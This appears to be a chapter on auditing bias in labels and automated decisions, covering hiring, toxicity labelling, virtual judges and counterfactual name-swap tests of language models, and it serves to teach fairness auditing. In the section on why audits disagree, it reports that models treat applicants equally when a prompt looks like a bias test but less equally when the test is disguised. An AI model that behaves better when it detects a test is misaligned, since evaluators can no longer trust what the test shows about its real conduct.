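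The likely reason is that a larger dataset reduces random error but not systematic error. Another ten years of decisions by the same assessors would still have wrongful rejection rates of 40% and 5%, and would give the model more examples of the difference to learn from. Methods that automatically collect more data on the group with the worse results can also choose the wrong group, as the 7.7% and 17.4% in the table suggest. Li and colleagues do not oppose collecting data, and new labels help if they come from a fairer process than the old ones.

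### What the records alone cannot settle

An auditor might hope to detect the problem from the 25-point difference in acceptance. But the same difference would appear if the assessors had made no mistakes and 32.5% of minority applicants and 57.5% of majority applicants were qualified. For each group,

acceptance rate = *q* × (1 − wrongful rejection rate) + (1 − *q*) × wrongful acceptance rate

where *q* is the share of applicants who are qualified. For the minority in the example, this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325. The file supplies only the 0.325, which leaves three unknowns in one equation.

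If minority applicants with the same degree and experience have lower acceptance rates, the applications alone cannot show whether the assessors were unfair or saw something relevant that was not in the file. Li and colleagues also argue that label bias exists only relative to the quality that someone wants to predict, so the same column of data can be accurate for one purpose and biased for another. Health costs, for example, are a good label for forecasting a hospital's budget but a poor one for finding the sickest patients. Researchers who add a known bias to labels can compare them with the originals, but an employer auditing real decisions has no such comparison until someone collects the data for it.

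### Toxicity labels and African American English

In the best-known audit of this kind, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language, one of 24,783 tweets and one of 99,996. They used the words in each tweet to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the smaller collection and 0.14 in the larger.

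A correlation does not prove that the labels are wrong. The researchers who built the smaller collection searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, some of which are slurs that African Americans have reclaimed and use among themselves. The tweets in African American English that such a search finds may not be typical of the dialect. A model can also learn a false signal from individually correct labels, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) explains in a review of the field. If most of the training posts that mention a group are abusive, the model learns to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse.

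Whatever caused the pattern, models trained on the tweets reproduced it. The classifier trained on the smaller collection marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, against 9.0% of such tweets in the English more typical of white users. For "abusive" in the larger collection, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. Yet the first classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, because so many of those tweets were labelled "offensive" that guessing "offensive" was usually right. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that white users were worse off.

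Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on other tweets. Those in African American English were more than twice as likely to be classed as offensive or abusive. Tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American in a survey were 1.5 times as likely as tweets by white people to be classed as offensive.

Sap and colleagues found stronger evidence about the labels by running an experiment on the labelling itself. They collected five new ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the writer's race. The third was told to consider the writer's likely race. The table gives the share of ratings of African American English tweets in which the worker answered "yes".

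| Information given to workers | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The differences from the first row were statistically significant, except for the small drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every condition, so their content cannot explain the change. But the experiment does not show which ratings were correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

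The pattern also holds beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five labelled sets of tweets, and all five flagged African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. Labels also depend partly on who assigns them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which people with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic, and posts written in African American English as more toxic, than other people did.

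The tweet experiment by Li and colleagues may understate the problem because, as they accept, its "more careful" labels may also contain some bias. Those labels were the majority votes in the smaller of the two collections that Sap and colleagues had examined. The workers had been told to judge context rather than particular words, but their votes still correlate with dialect.

### Relabelling a sample

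The most direct audit is to have some of the old cases judged again under better conditions. The auditor first draws a random sample from each combination of group and recorded decision. The sample must include rejected applications, because those are the only place to find wrongful rejections. Several assessors then judge each case independently, using written criteria and without seeing the old decision. The auditor then scales the results up to the whole file.

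Suppose the auditor of the 10,000 applications draws 200 from each combination of group and decision, 800 in all, and the new assessors judge them correctly. Among the 200 rejected minority applications, they should find about 59 qualified people (29.5%), which suggests about 597 among all 2,025 minority rejections. Among the 200 accepted minority applications, they should find about 185 qualified people, which suggests about 902 among all 975 minority acceptances. The estimated wrongful rejection rate, meaning the share of qualified applicants who were rejected, is 597 ÷ (597 + 902), or about 40%, for the minority. The same calculation gives about 5% for the majority.

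With chance variation in the sample of rejections, the minority estimate could range from about 34% to 45%, and the majority estimate from about 2% to 8%. These ranges are far apart, so 800 cases are enough to detect a gap this large. Detecting a gap of a few points would take many more. The firm can then use the rates to prune or reweight the labels.

The calculation assumes that the new assessors are right. If they repeat half of the old wrongful rejections of minority applicants, the audit will find only 300 of the 600 and put the rate at 25% instead of 40%. Hiring experts does not guarantee correct assessments. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that experts and crowdworkers show similar biases when they label hate speech, and notes that people who do not speak African American English are overrepresented on Amazon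 Mechanical Turk, where many researchers recruit workers. A majority vote removes assessors' random errors but keeps any prejudice that most of them share.

Whether assessors should know the person's group can depend on what they are judging. For job applications, the natural choice is to remove names and other group signals, because they have no bearing on whether someone can do the work. For tweets, assessors may need to recognise the dialect to understand the words. Sap and colleagues obtained fewer "offensive" ratings by giving annotators more information about the writer, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompts can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. An auditor can test the effect by having part of the sample relabelled with the information and part without it, preferably with some assessors who speak the dialect.

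### Comparing with a more careful measure

When a better measure of the same quality exists but is too expensive to use on everyone, an auditor can use it to check the recorded labels for a sample of people and compare the errors in each group. For example, a hospital can check oximeter readings against blood tests, and a firm can give a sample of past applicants a structured work test.

A firm can check its past hiring decisions against how the people it hired later performed in the job. This can reveal wrongful acceptances but not wrongful rejections, because the firm never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In the example, the firm could find the 700 unqualified majority applicants it hired, but none of the 600 qualified minority applicants it rejected. If the firm measures performance by managers' ratings, those ratings may contain the same bias as the hiring decisions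 they are supposed to check.

A measure that looks more objective can still have a construct gap. US courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but its developers train it on rearrest records. Arrests depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Fogliato and others, which found that even small biases in such labels are enough to make performance differ across racial groups. A model that predicts rearrest fairly can therefore still be unfair in predicting reoffending.

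### Virtual judges

Another way to look for inconsistency is to give the same cases to several decision-makers and compare their answers. Judges rarely agree to this, and Zambrano (2025) remarks in *The Judge Variable* that they tend to take offence at the suggestion. Some researchers instead train "virtual judges", models that each learn from a different subset of past rulings, and check whether their outputs differ.

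Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, applied this to Chinese criminal cases, drawn from a collection of 2.6 million. They divided the cases by region and trained one model per region to predict sentence length from a description of the facts. They then ran every model on the same unseen cases. They scored each case by dividing the standard deviation of the models' predictions by the standard deviation of actual sentences, then averaged the scores. A score of zero means the models agree completely. If three models predict 6, 9 and 12 months for a theft, the standard deviation of their predictions is 2.4 months. If actual sentences for theft have a standard deviation of 10 months, the case scores 0.24.

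Across seven regions, the average score ranged from 0.27 for intentional injury to 0.87 for providing a place to use drugs. When Wang and colleagues grouped the cases by the defendant's gender instead, the scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. They concluded that region matters much more than gender. In a simulation, they lengthened or shortened the sentences of different groups by known amounts, and the score rose with the size of the change (correlations above 0.94).

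Their own results also show why the score is hard to interpret. In the simulation, it stayed above zero even when the groups' sentences were identical, because two models never learn exactly the same thing. To see how much this matters in practice, they split real cases from one region into seven random groups. Here are the results for three crimes.

| Crime | Seven regions | Seven random groups from one region |
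|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 |
| Traffic offence | 0.553 | 0.127 |

For traffic offences, most of the disagreement does seem to follow region. For fraud, a random division produces about four fifths of it.

The score depends just as much on the design of the models. When the regional models shared a component trained on all regions together, the score for theft fell from 0.376 to 0.056, although the rulings had not changed. The average prediction error also fell, from 6.7 to 5.2 months. Because the more accurate models disagreed far less, part of the original disagreement may have come from poor models rather than from the courts. Wang and colleagues instead present the shared component as a way to remove bias from the models.

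The gender and regional scores are also hard to compare because the formula gives lower values for two models than for seven, even when individual models differ by the same typical amount. If the differences are random, the two-model score will be about 36% lower. The gender scores were 40% to 63% lower than the regional ones, so the number of groups may explain a good part of the difference.

The strongest objection to comparing regional models is that the comparison doesn't measure legal fairness. The models may disagree because judges in two regions hear different kinds of fraud, or because the written facts omit something that properly affected the sentence. Wang and colleagues list economic conditions, education levels and public opinion as possible causes and leave the question open. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence of fairness, because their predictions for defendants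 from one group would still match if every court treated that group too harshly by the same amount.

Later studies apply the method to individual decision-makers. Zambrano trained models on 18,937 French rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. The best models trained on one judge's rulings scored 92.85% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings scored 82.63%. Individual judges therefore seem to have stable habits. But French law lists the factors a judge may consider without ranking them, so two judges can disagree while both follow the law.

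In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) modelled 21 magistrates who decide whether people accused of minor crimes in Harris County, Texas, can go free without paying cash bail. Similar cases got the same ruling 76% of the time from the same magistrate and about 55% of the time from different ones. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables. That is a reason to look more closely at those magistrates, but it doesn't prove they were unfair, because race may stand in for facts missing from the data.

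Missing facts were common. In about 18% of cases, no simple model that fitted a magistrate's decisions well could predict the ruling. Manchanda and colleagues read the files of 100 such cases and found that all of them were explained by errors in the forms, charges in other counties, or case details missing from the database. An auditor with only the database might have blamed arbitrary judging.

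The engineering firm could use a modest version of the method by training one model on each manager's decisions and running all the models on the same applications. It should also split one manager's decisions at random and train a model on each part, to measure how much predictions differ when the manager is the same. If the predictions of two managers' models differ much more than that on women's applications, those applications are a good place to start relabelling, though the comparison can't show which manager was right.

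### Labels written by earlier models

The labels discussed so far came from people, but many firms now have files in which software made or suggested some of the decisions. A new model trained on such a file learns partly from the old software. Copying the decisions exactly would preserve the existing level of bias, but a model that favours the more common answer can increase it. In the example, a model that knew only each applicant's group and always chose the more likely label would accept every majority applicant and reject every minority one.

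Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a related process with model-written text rather than model-made decisions, so their results are indirect evidence about labels. They first trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies by continuing the openings of real ones, and was trained on them. They repeated this for five rounds.

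After each round of training on synthetic text, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's actual profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. For each profession, Proskurina and colleagues subtracted the share of women it classified correctly from the share of men, then averaged the 28 gaps, giving large ones extra weight. This average rose from 13.2 points before the first round to 15.8 after it and 19.4 after the fifth. When they trained the model repeatedly on human biographies instead, the average stayed between 11 and 13. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely moved after the first round of synthetic text, from 42.1% to 42.0%, so a developer who checked only general performance would have missed the change.

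The results behind the average are very uneven. In this table, a positive number means the model recognised men in the profession more often, and a negative number means it recognised women more often.

| Profession | Gap before the first round | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney | +20.5 | +49.0 |
| Professor | +21.7 | +31.2 |
| Pastor | +43.8 | +42.3 |
| Photographer | 0.0 | 0.0 |
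| Interior designer | −30.1 | −20.7 |
| Nurse | −8.8 | −42.8 |

The gaps for attorneys and nurses grew sharply in the direction of the stereotype, while the gap for interior designers shrank after reaching −49.3 in the fourth round. The average gap also depended on how the model wrote the biographies. When it wrote each one from three human examples instead of continuing a real opening, the average gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. This decrease was hardly an improvement, because the share of professions the model identified correctly also fell, from 78.9% to 71.7%.

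Starting from a fresh model in each round did not prevent the increase, which suggests that the synthetic text itself was part of the cause. The experiment tested one small model and one kind of text, so larger models may behave differently. A firm that lets software screen applications can at least record which decisions came from a person and which from a model, so that auditors can check the two separately.

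## Testing a system by changing only the group signals

Counterfactual evaluation tests how the finished system treats people, whereas an association score describes its embeddings and an audit describes its labels. The tester gives the system both versions of each counterfactual pair and compares the scores. This doesn't require true labels, because both versions describe the same qualifications. The method also works on a commercial product whose inner workings the tester cannot see. It grew out of field experiments on hiring and a definition of fairness based on cause and effect.

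### Correspondence experiments

In a correspondence experiment, researchers apply for real jobs as invented people and vary only a sign of group membership. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known one in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They used birth certificates to find names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many did not link to the expected race. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés and randomly gave an African American name to one of the stronger and one of the weaker. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues later reused the experiment's names in an embedding test.

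Résumés with white-sounding names led to a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African American names. An experiment using only the weaker résumés would therefore have found a smaller gap.

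Later experiments have been much larger. In 2022, Kline and colleagues used more than 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points (cited in Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026). Software is easier to test than employers because a tester can submit the same application under both names without arousing suspicion. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts the 2022 design to language models, with 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for 6,006 real job postings.

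### The causal definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Their definition relies on a causal model, a set of equations that state what influences what. *A* is the protected attribute, *X* is everything else on record, and *Ŷ*ₐ is the prediction when the attribute has the value *a*. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a*′,

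P(*Ŷ*ₐ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*ₐ′ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

Both sides concern the same person, with record *x* and actual attribute *a*. To calculate the right side, the analyst infers the person's hidden background factors from the record, sets the attribute to its other value, and then recalculates everything the attribute influences.

Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In this illustration with invented numbers, a driver's preference for red equals their aggression, plus 2 for members of the group. A member with an aggression of 3 therefore has a preference of 5. The table shows the risk score that each of two pricing rules would give this driver.

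| Pricing rule | Actual driver | Only the recorded race changes | Race and its effects change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for red | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Preference for red, minus 2 for group members | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The rule that ignores race passes a simple swap test but is unfair by the causal definition, because it charges group members for a taste unrelated to accidents. The rule that uses race to correct for this taste satisfies the causal definition but fails the swap test, so neither test can replace the other.

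Changing the name on a CV corresponds to the middle column. It doesn't change anything else that might have been different if the applicant had grown up as a boy, such as encouragement to learn programming. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, say that their name swaps are counterfactuals in Bertrand and Mullainathan's sense, not in Kusner's, and do not carry the stronger guarantee.

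The causal definition is also much harder to apply, because someone has to supply the causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the analyst must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. Researchers disagree about what the definition implies. Rosenblatt (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm that satisfies the definition must select all groups at equal rates, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion. Much of the appeal of a text swap is that it needs no causal model.

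### Running the test

The tester first chooses which signals to change. Most testers change names, and they need many because any single name has associations of its own. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives the male and female versions of an application the same surname. The tester then generates the pairs, changing every signal that would contradict the new name, including pronouns and email addresses.

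The first of two checks on the pairs is whether the system picks up the group signal, because a small gap in its results is weak evidence of equal treatment if it does not. Keita and colleagues gave four models 504 applications containing names, pronouns and club memberships, and asked which group each applicant belonged to. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants almost perfectly, but Native American applicants only 48% of the time and white applicants 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

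The other check is whether anything relevant changed along with the signal. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male versions also contained words like "decisive", and the female versions words like "empathetic". The researchers separated the effect of the gender signals from that of the descriptive words on 300 résumés. When the wording was otherwise identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words for the rest.

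The tester then scores both versions with the same instructions and settings, counting refusals as results. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) warn in *Position* that many audits discard refusals, which hides cases where a model helps one group but refuses another.

The counterfactual gap is the average signed difference over all *n* pairs:

counterfactual gap = sum of (score of male version − score of female version) ÷ *n*

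standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √*n*

With many pairs, the gap plus or minus two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if a few names appear in most of them. Bertrand and Mullainathan's result stayed significant when they allowed for similar responses to the same first name or from the same employer.

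Suppose the engineering firm tests its system on six applications, scored from 0 to 100.

| Post | Male version | Female version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design engineer | 74 | 68 | +6 |
| Site engineer | 66 | 62 | +4 |
| Test engineer | 71 | 66 | +5 |
| Office manager | 63 | 68 | −5 |
| Receptionist | 58 | 62 | −4 |
| Personnel assistant | 64 | 70 | −6 |

Both versions average 66, so the counterfactual gap is zero. The standard deviation of the differences is 5.5 and the standard error is 2.3. With so few pairs, the interval needs a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 2, which gives 0 ± 5.8. The gap is +5 (± 2.5) for the engineering posts alone and −5 (± 2.5) for the office posts alone. The system favours men for engineering and women for office work, and these opposite gaps cancel out in the overall average.

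A tester can catch this by averaging the differences without their signs, which here gives 5. However, random variation also pushes an unsigned average above zero, so the tester needs to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Reporting the signed gap for each type of post avoids this problem, if the tester chooses the types in advance.

Opposite effects also occur among human employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 8.4% of employers favoured the white names and 3.5% favoured the African American names. The net difference is 4.9 points, but 11.9% of employers treated the two groups differently. Chance and differences between the résumés explain part of the 11.9%, since in about two thirds of these cases the employer called back only one applicant.

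### When the changed word should change the answer

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the method to toxicity classifiers. Theirs gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. They defined counterfactual token fairness, which requires that swapping one identity term for another never changes the score by more than a small tolerance ε:

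|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

Here *f*(*x*) is the score of the original text and *f*(*x*′) is the score of the swapped version. Garg and colleagues measured how far a classifier falls short by averaging the absolute differences between these scores over all possible swaps. Their classifier was trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and gave scores from 0 to 1. Swapping among 35 identity terms changed its score by an average of 0.140 on short comments that people had judged harmless and 0.241 on toxic comments.

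The figure for toxic comments is hard to interpret because some of those scores should change. "That's so gay" uses the identity term as an insult, while "That's so straight" does not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group. They therefore relied mainly on the harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs are less likely but still possible. In their example, "black power" becomes far more threatening when "white" replaces "black".

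Asymmetric pairs are also a reason to distrust a very low gap. Garg and colleagues trained another classifier to give nearly equal scores to swapped versions. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier caught, and 27 of them had asymmetric pairs. It also caught 20 toxic comments that the original missed, none of which had an asymmetric pair. Part of the reduction in the gap came from ignoring information the classifier needed.

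The test also covers only the terms on its list. When Garg and colleagues replaced every listed term with a single marker, the gap for those terms fell to zero, but the gap for 12 terms outside the list was 0.090, almost the same as the original classifier's 0.091. A tester who uses the developer's list can therefore pass a system that still treats other groups unequally.

Job applications contain fewer asymmetric pairs than insults do, but a CV that mentions maternity leave stops making sense if the applicant's sex is changed. In medicine, the right advice can depend on the patient's sex. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues kept only health questions whose correct answer does not depend on race or gender.

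### Test frameworks for language models

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a program that tries to make these tests repeatable. It treats fairness like any other property in software testing. Each test case records the purpose of the prompt, the preceding conversation, the swapped prompts, the model's settings and a fairness threshold. The program compares the meanings of the answers and marks the case as a pass or a fail. In trials on GPT, Llama and Mistral models, it detected up to 60% more violations than an existing method that checks whether answers stay consistent under fixed changes to the prompt. Comparing meanings suits open-ended answers, but it may miss an unfair difference in a single number, such as a salary.

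*SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) provides 120,640 ready-made pairs of prompts covering nine types of bias, each phrased as a question, a recommendation, a direction or a request for clarification. The researchers had GPT-4o mini reduce each item in CrowS-Pairs to a topic and two groups, checked the results by hand, and had the same model write the prompts. CrowS-Pairs has known faults, and some may have carried over. Some pairs also look asymmetric. One pair is about how "ease of employment" affects men and how it affects women, and the accurate answers may well differ.

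### Why audits of language models disagree

Audits that swap names in job applications and similar requests have reached contradictory results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight. Two, led by Gaebler and by Tamkin, found that models favoured women and minorities. Four, led by Salinas, Lippens, Armstrong and An (2024), found the reverse. The other two had mixed results. In one, by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred female names when choosing among several candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one at a time.

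Lukk suspected that the test format explained much of the disagreement, so Lukk varied the format and kept the models and material the same. The material was 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that suggested the writer's race and gender. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among several requests.

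When the models rated one request at a time, they rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below white claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places below white claimants, a difference that could be due to chance, and Black claimants ranked about the same as white claimants. The models favoured Asian claimants in one format and disadvantaged them in the other, although every difference was small. One possible reason is that a model can rate everyone highly but has to put someone last in a ranking.

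The test format cannot explain all of the earlier contradictions. The audits led by Gaebler, Salinas, Lippens and Armstrong all had models rate one candidate at a time, but their results still differed on the direction of the bias. The audits also used different models and prompts. An employer should test its system in the format it uses, which for a shortlist often means comparing candidates with each other.

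The money task produced the clearest sign that models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Requests in the transparent sets differed only in the names, while each request in the disguised sets also described a different situation. Lukk rotated the names in the disguised sets so that every group appeared equally often in each situation.

| | Transparent sets | Disguised sets |
|---|---|---|
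| Share of sets varying race that the median model split equally | 100% | 2% |
| Share of sets varying gender that the median model split equally | 100% | 28% |
| Average unsigned gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average unsigned gap by gender | $25 | $102 |

Lukk suggests that the models may split equally because they detect a test, because the prompts resemble bias tests in their training data, or because equal shares are the right answer when only the names differ. But a model that followed this last principle should not produce larger gaps when the comparison is less obvious. Some of the increase in gaps may be random, because amounts vary more when the requests differ and an unsigned average counts that variation as a gap. Even so, a test that shows a model two identical applications side by side probably understates the differences the model would produce among real applications.

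Morla and colleagues cite hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias worked in simple prompts but failed once the prompts included realistic context. Keita and colleagues report that the resulting bias favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

The type of prompt can also determine whether a model passes. Vladimirova and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four kinds of writing about men and women who were Christian or Muslim. They looked for stereotyped keywords and set the limit at a rate of 5%. The rate exceeded that limit for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none when it wrote a personnel memo.

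Test results also depend on which signal indicates the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, and signalled the user's race through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or dialect. They measured how each signal changed the answers compared with no signal. Different lists of Black names produced almost identical changes, with a correlation of 0.99. The changes produced by dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those produced by other signals for the same group. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them. A test that uses names therefore does not show how a model responds to dialect.

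Some careful audits find little or no bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and changed only the names in job applications, loan applications and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and switching between rating and ranking mattered about as much as the applicant's group. Morla and colleagues analyzed 7,909 decisions from four models and found a small effect in some of their hiring tests, where white men's names received the lowest scores. These results make a large, universal bias against minority names unlikely in current models, but they do not rule out bias in a particular firm's system.

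### What swapped names leave out

Besides race and sex, a name can suggest social class, and it can suggest age because first names go in and out of fashion. To look for a class effect, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had chosen it, and found little relationship. Morla and colleagues, however, found that the perceived social class of the names in their own test closely followed perceived race. Their test can therefore show that a model reacts to a set of names, but not whether it reacts to race or to class. A tester can reduce the problem by matching names on class and decade of birth.

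Writing style is harder to swap than a name. *The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that labelled a cheerful message as negative when it contained "Yup" and "goin" instead of "Yes" and "going". The message had no identity term to replace, so someone must rewrite the text to create a pair, which can also change its tone or formality. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate their prompts into African American English and had a native speaker review the results.

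Liu and colleagues also show that a name swap can miss a serious effect. They trained a sentiment classifier on tweets in which white authors had four positive examples for every negative one, and Black authors had the reverse. The classifier then missed 21% of positive tweets by white authors and 63% of those by Black authors. Because the difference lay in the writing, swapping names in these tweets would not have revealed it.

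A system can have a counterfactual gap of zero and still be unfair. A swap checks whether the system treats two versions of one text alike, but it doesn't measure whether errors fall equally on the different texts that people really write. Garg and colleagues' retrained classifier had a gap of only 0.002 on harmless comments, but the average difference between identity groups in the share of toxic comments it caught had grown from 8.2 to 11.2 percentage points.

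In hiring, the greatest danger is an unfair weight on something that both versions share. Suppose the engineering firm's managers used to mark down anyone with a career break, and the system learned to subtract 10 points for one. If 30% of women and 5% of men have had a break, women lose 3 points on average and men lose 0.5. The counterfactual gap is zero, because the break stays in the application when the names are swapped. But if breaks have no bearing on the work, the system puts women at an unfair disadvantage of 2.5 points on average.

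Interests and choice of words can have the same effect. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, cite earlier work on biographies in which some words still indicated gender after researchers had removed names and pronouns. A tester can extend the method by changing the suspect item itself, for example by adding a career break to one application in each identical pair. This would reveal the 10-point penalty, but to decide whether it is justified, the firm needs evidence about whether people who have taken breaks do the job less well.

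## Testing whether decisions stay the same

A counterfactual gap measures a difference in scores, but the decision is what affects applicants. If a firm interviews everyone who scores at least 65, an applicant whose score drops from 74 to 68 still gets an interview, while one whose score drops from 66 to 62 does not. In a decision-consistency test, the tester changes only features that should be irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. The changed feature can be a group signal, as in counterfactual pairs, or something else, such as the prestige of a university or the wording of a sentence. The tester can even change nothing and run the system again. The test has one system decide the same case several times, unlike virtual judges, which are several models deciding one case.

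The test rests on the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) trace this principle to legal and philosophical theories of fair procedure. They also mention individual fairness, a related idea that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, which holds that similar individuals should receive similar outcomes. Applying individual fairness to two real applicants requires agreement on how similar they are. A consistency test mostly avoids this problem because both versions describe the same person, so the tester has to defend only the claim that the changed feature is irrelevant.

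### The flip rate

The usual measure is the share of pairs on which the decision changes:

flip rate = number of pairs with different decisions ÷ number of pairs

The engineering firm's six test applications had a counterfactual gap of zero, because the system favoured men for engineering posts and women for office posts. With a cut-off of 65, swapping the applicant's gender changes the decision on three of the six. Only the male version gets an interview for site engineer, and only the female version gets one for office manager and personnel assistant. The flip rate of 50% reveals differences that cancelled out in the average score.

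However, the flip rate doesn't show whether the changed decisions favour men or women. It would still be 50% if all three changes had gone against women. It also depends on the cut-off, even when the scores stay the same. At a cut-off of 60, only the decision on the receptionist changes. At 75, the firm interviews nobody, so the flip rate is zero.

### The noise floor and its arithmetic

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same application can get a different decision on a second run. The noise floor is the flip rate when nothing relevant has changed. Without knowing the noise floor, a tester can't tell whether a flip rate of 10% reflects a serious bias or none.

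Suppose the system offers an interview to the female version of an application with probability 0.5 and to the male version with probability 0.6. If each version is run once, the decisions differ when only the woman gets an interview (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20) or only the man does (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30), so the flip rate is 50%. Two runs of the same version also differ, with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% for the female version and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% for the male version. Random variation alone therefore produces an average flip rate of 49%, and the ten-point advantage for men adds only one point.

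This holds in general, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors*. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a yes for the two versions,

flip rate = average of the two floors + (*p* − *q*)²

A ten-point effect adds 0.1², which is 0.01. Only large effects stand out clearly.

| Chance of a yes, version A | Chance of a yes, version B | Flip rate | Average floor | Excess |
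|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| 10% | 20% | 26% | 25% | 1 point |
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 81 points |

A tester who measures the floor on only one version can be misled further. If the chance of a given decision is 60% for one version and 70% for the other, the flip rate between them is 46%, but repeated runs of the 60% version alone give a floor of 48%. The flip rate is then below the floor even though the versions differ by ten points.

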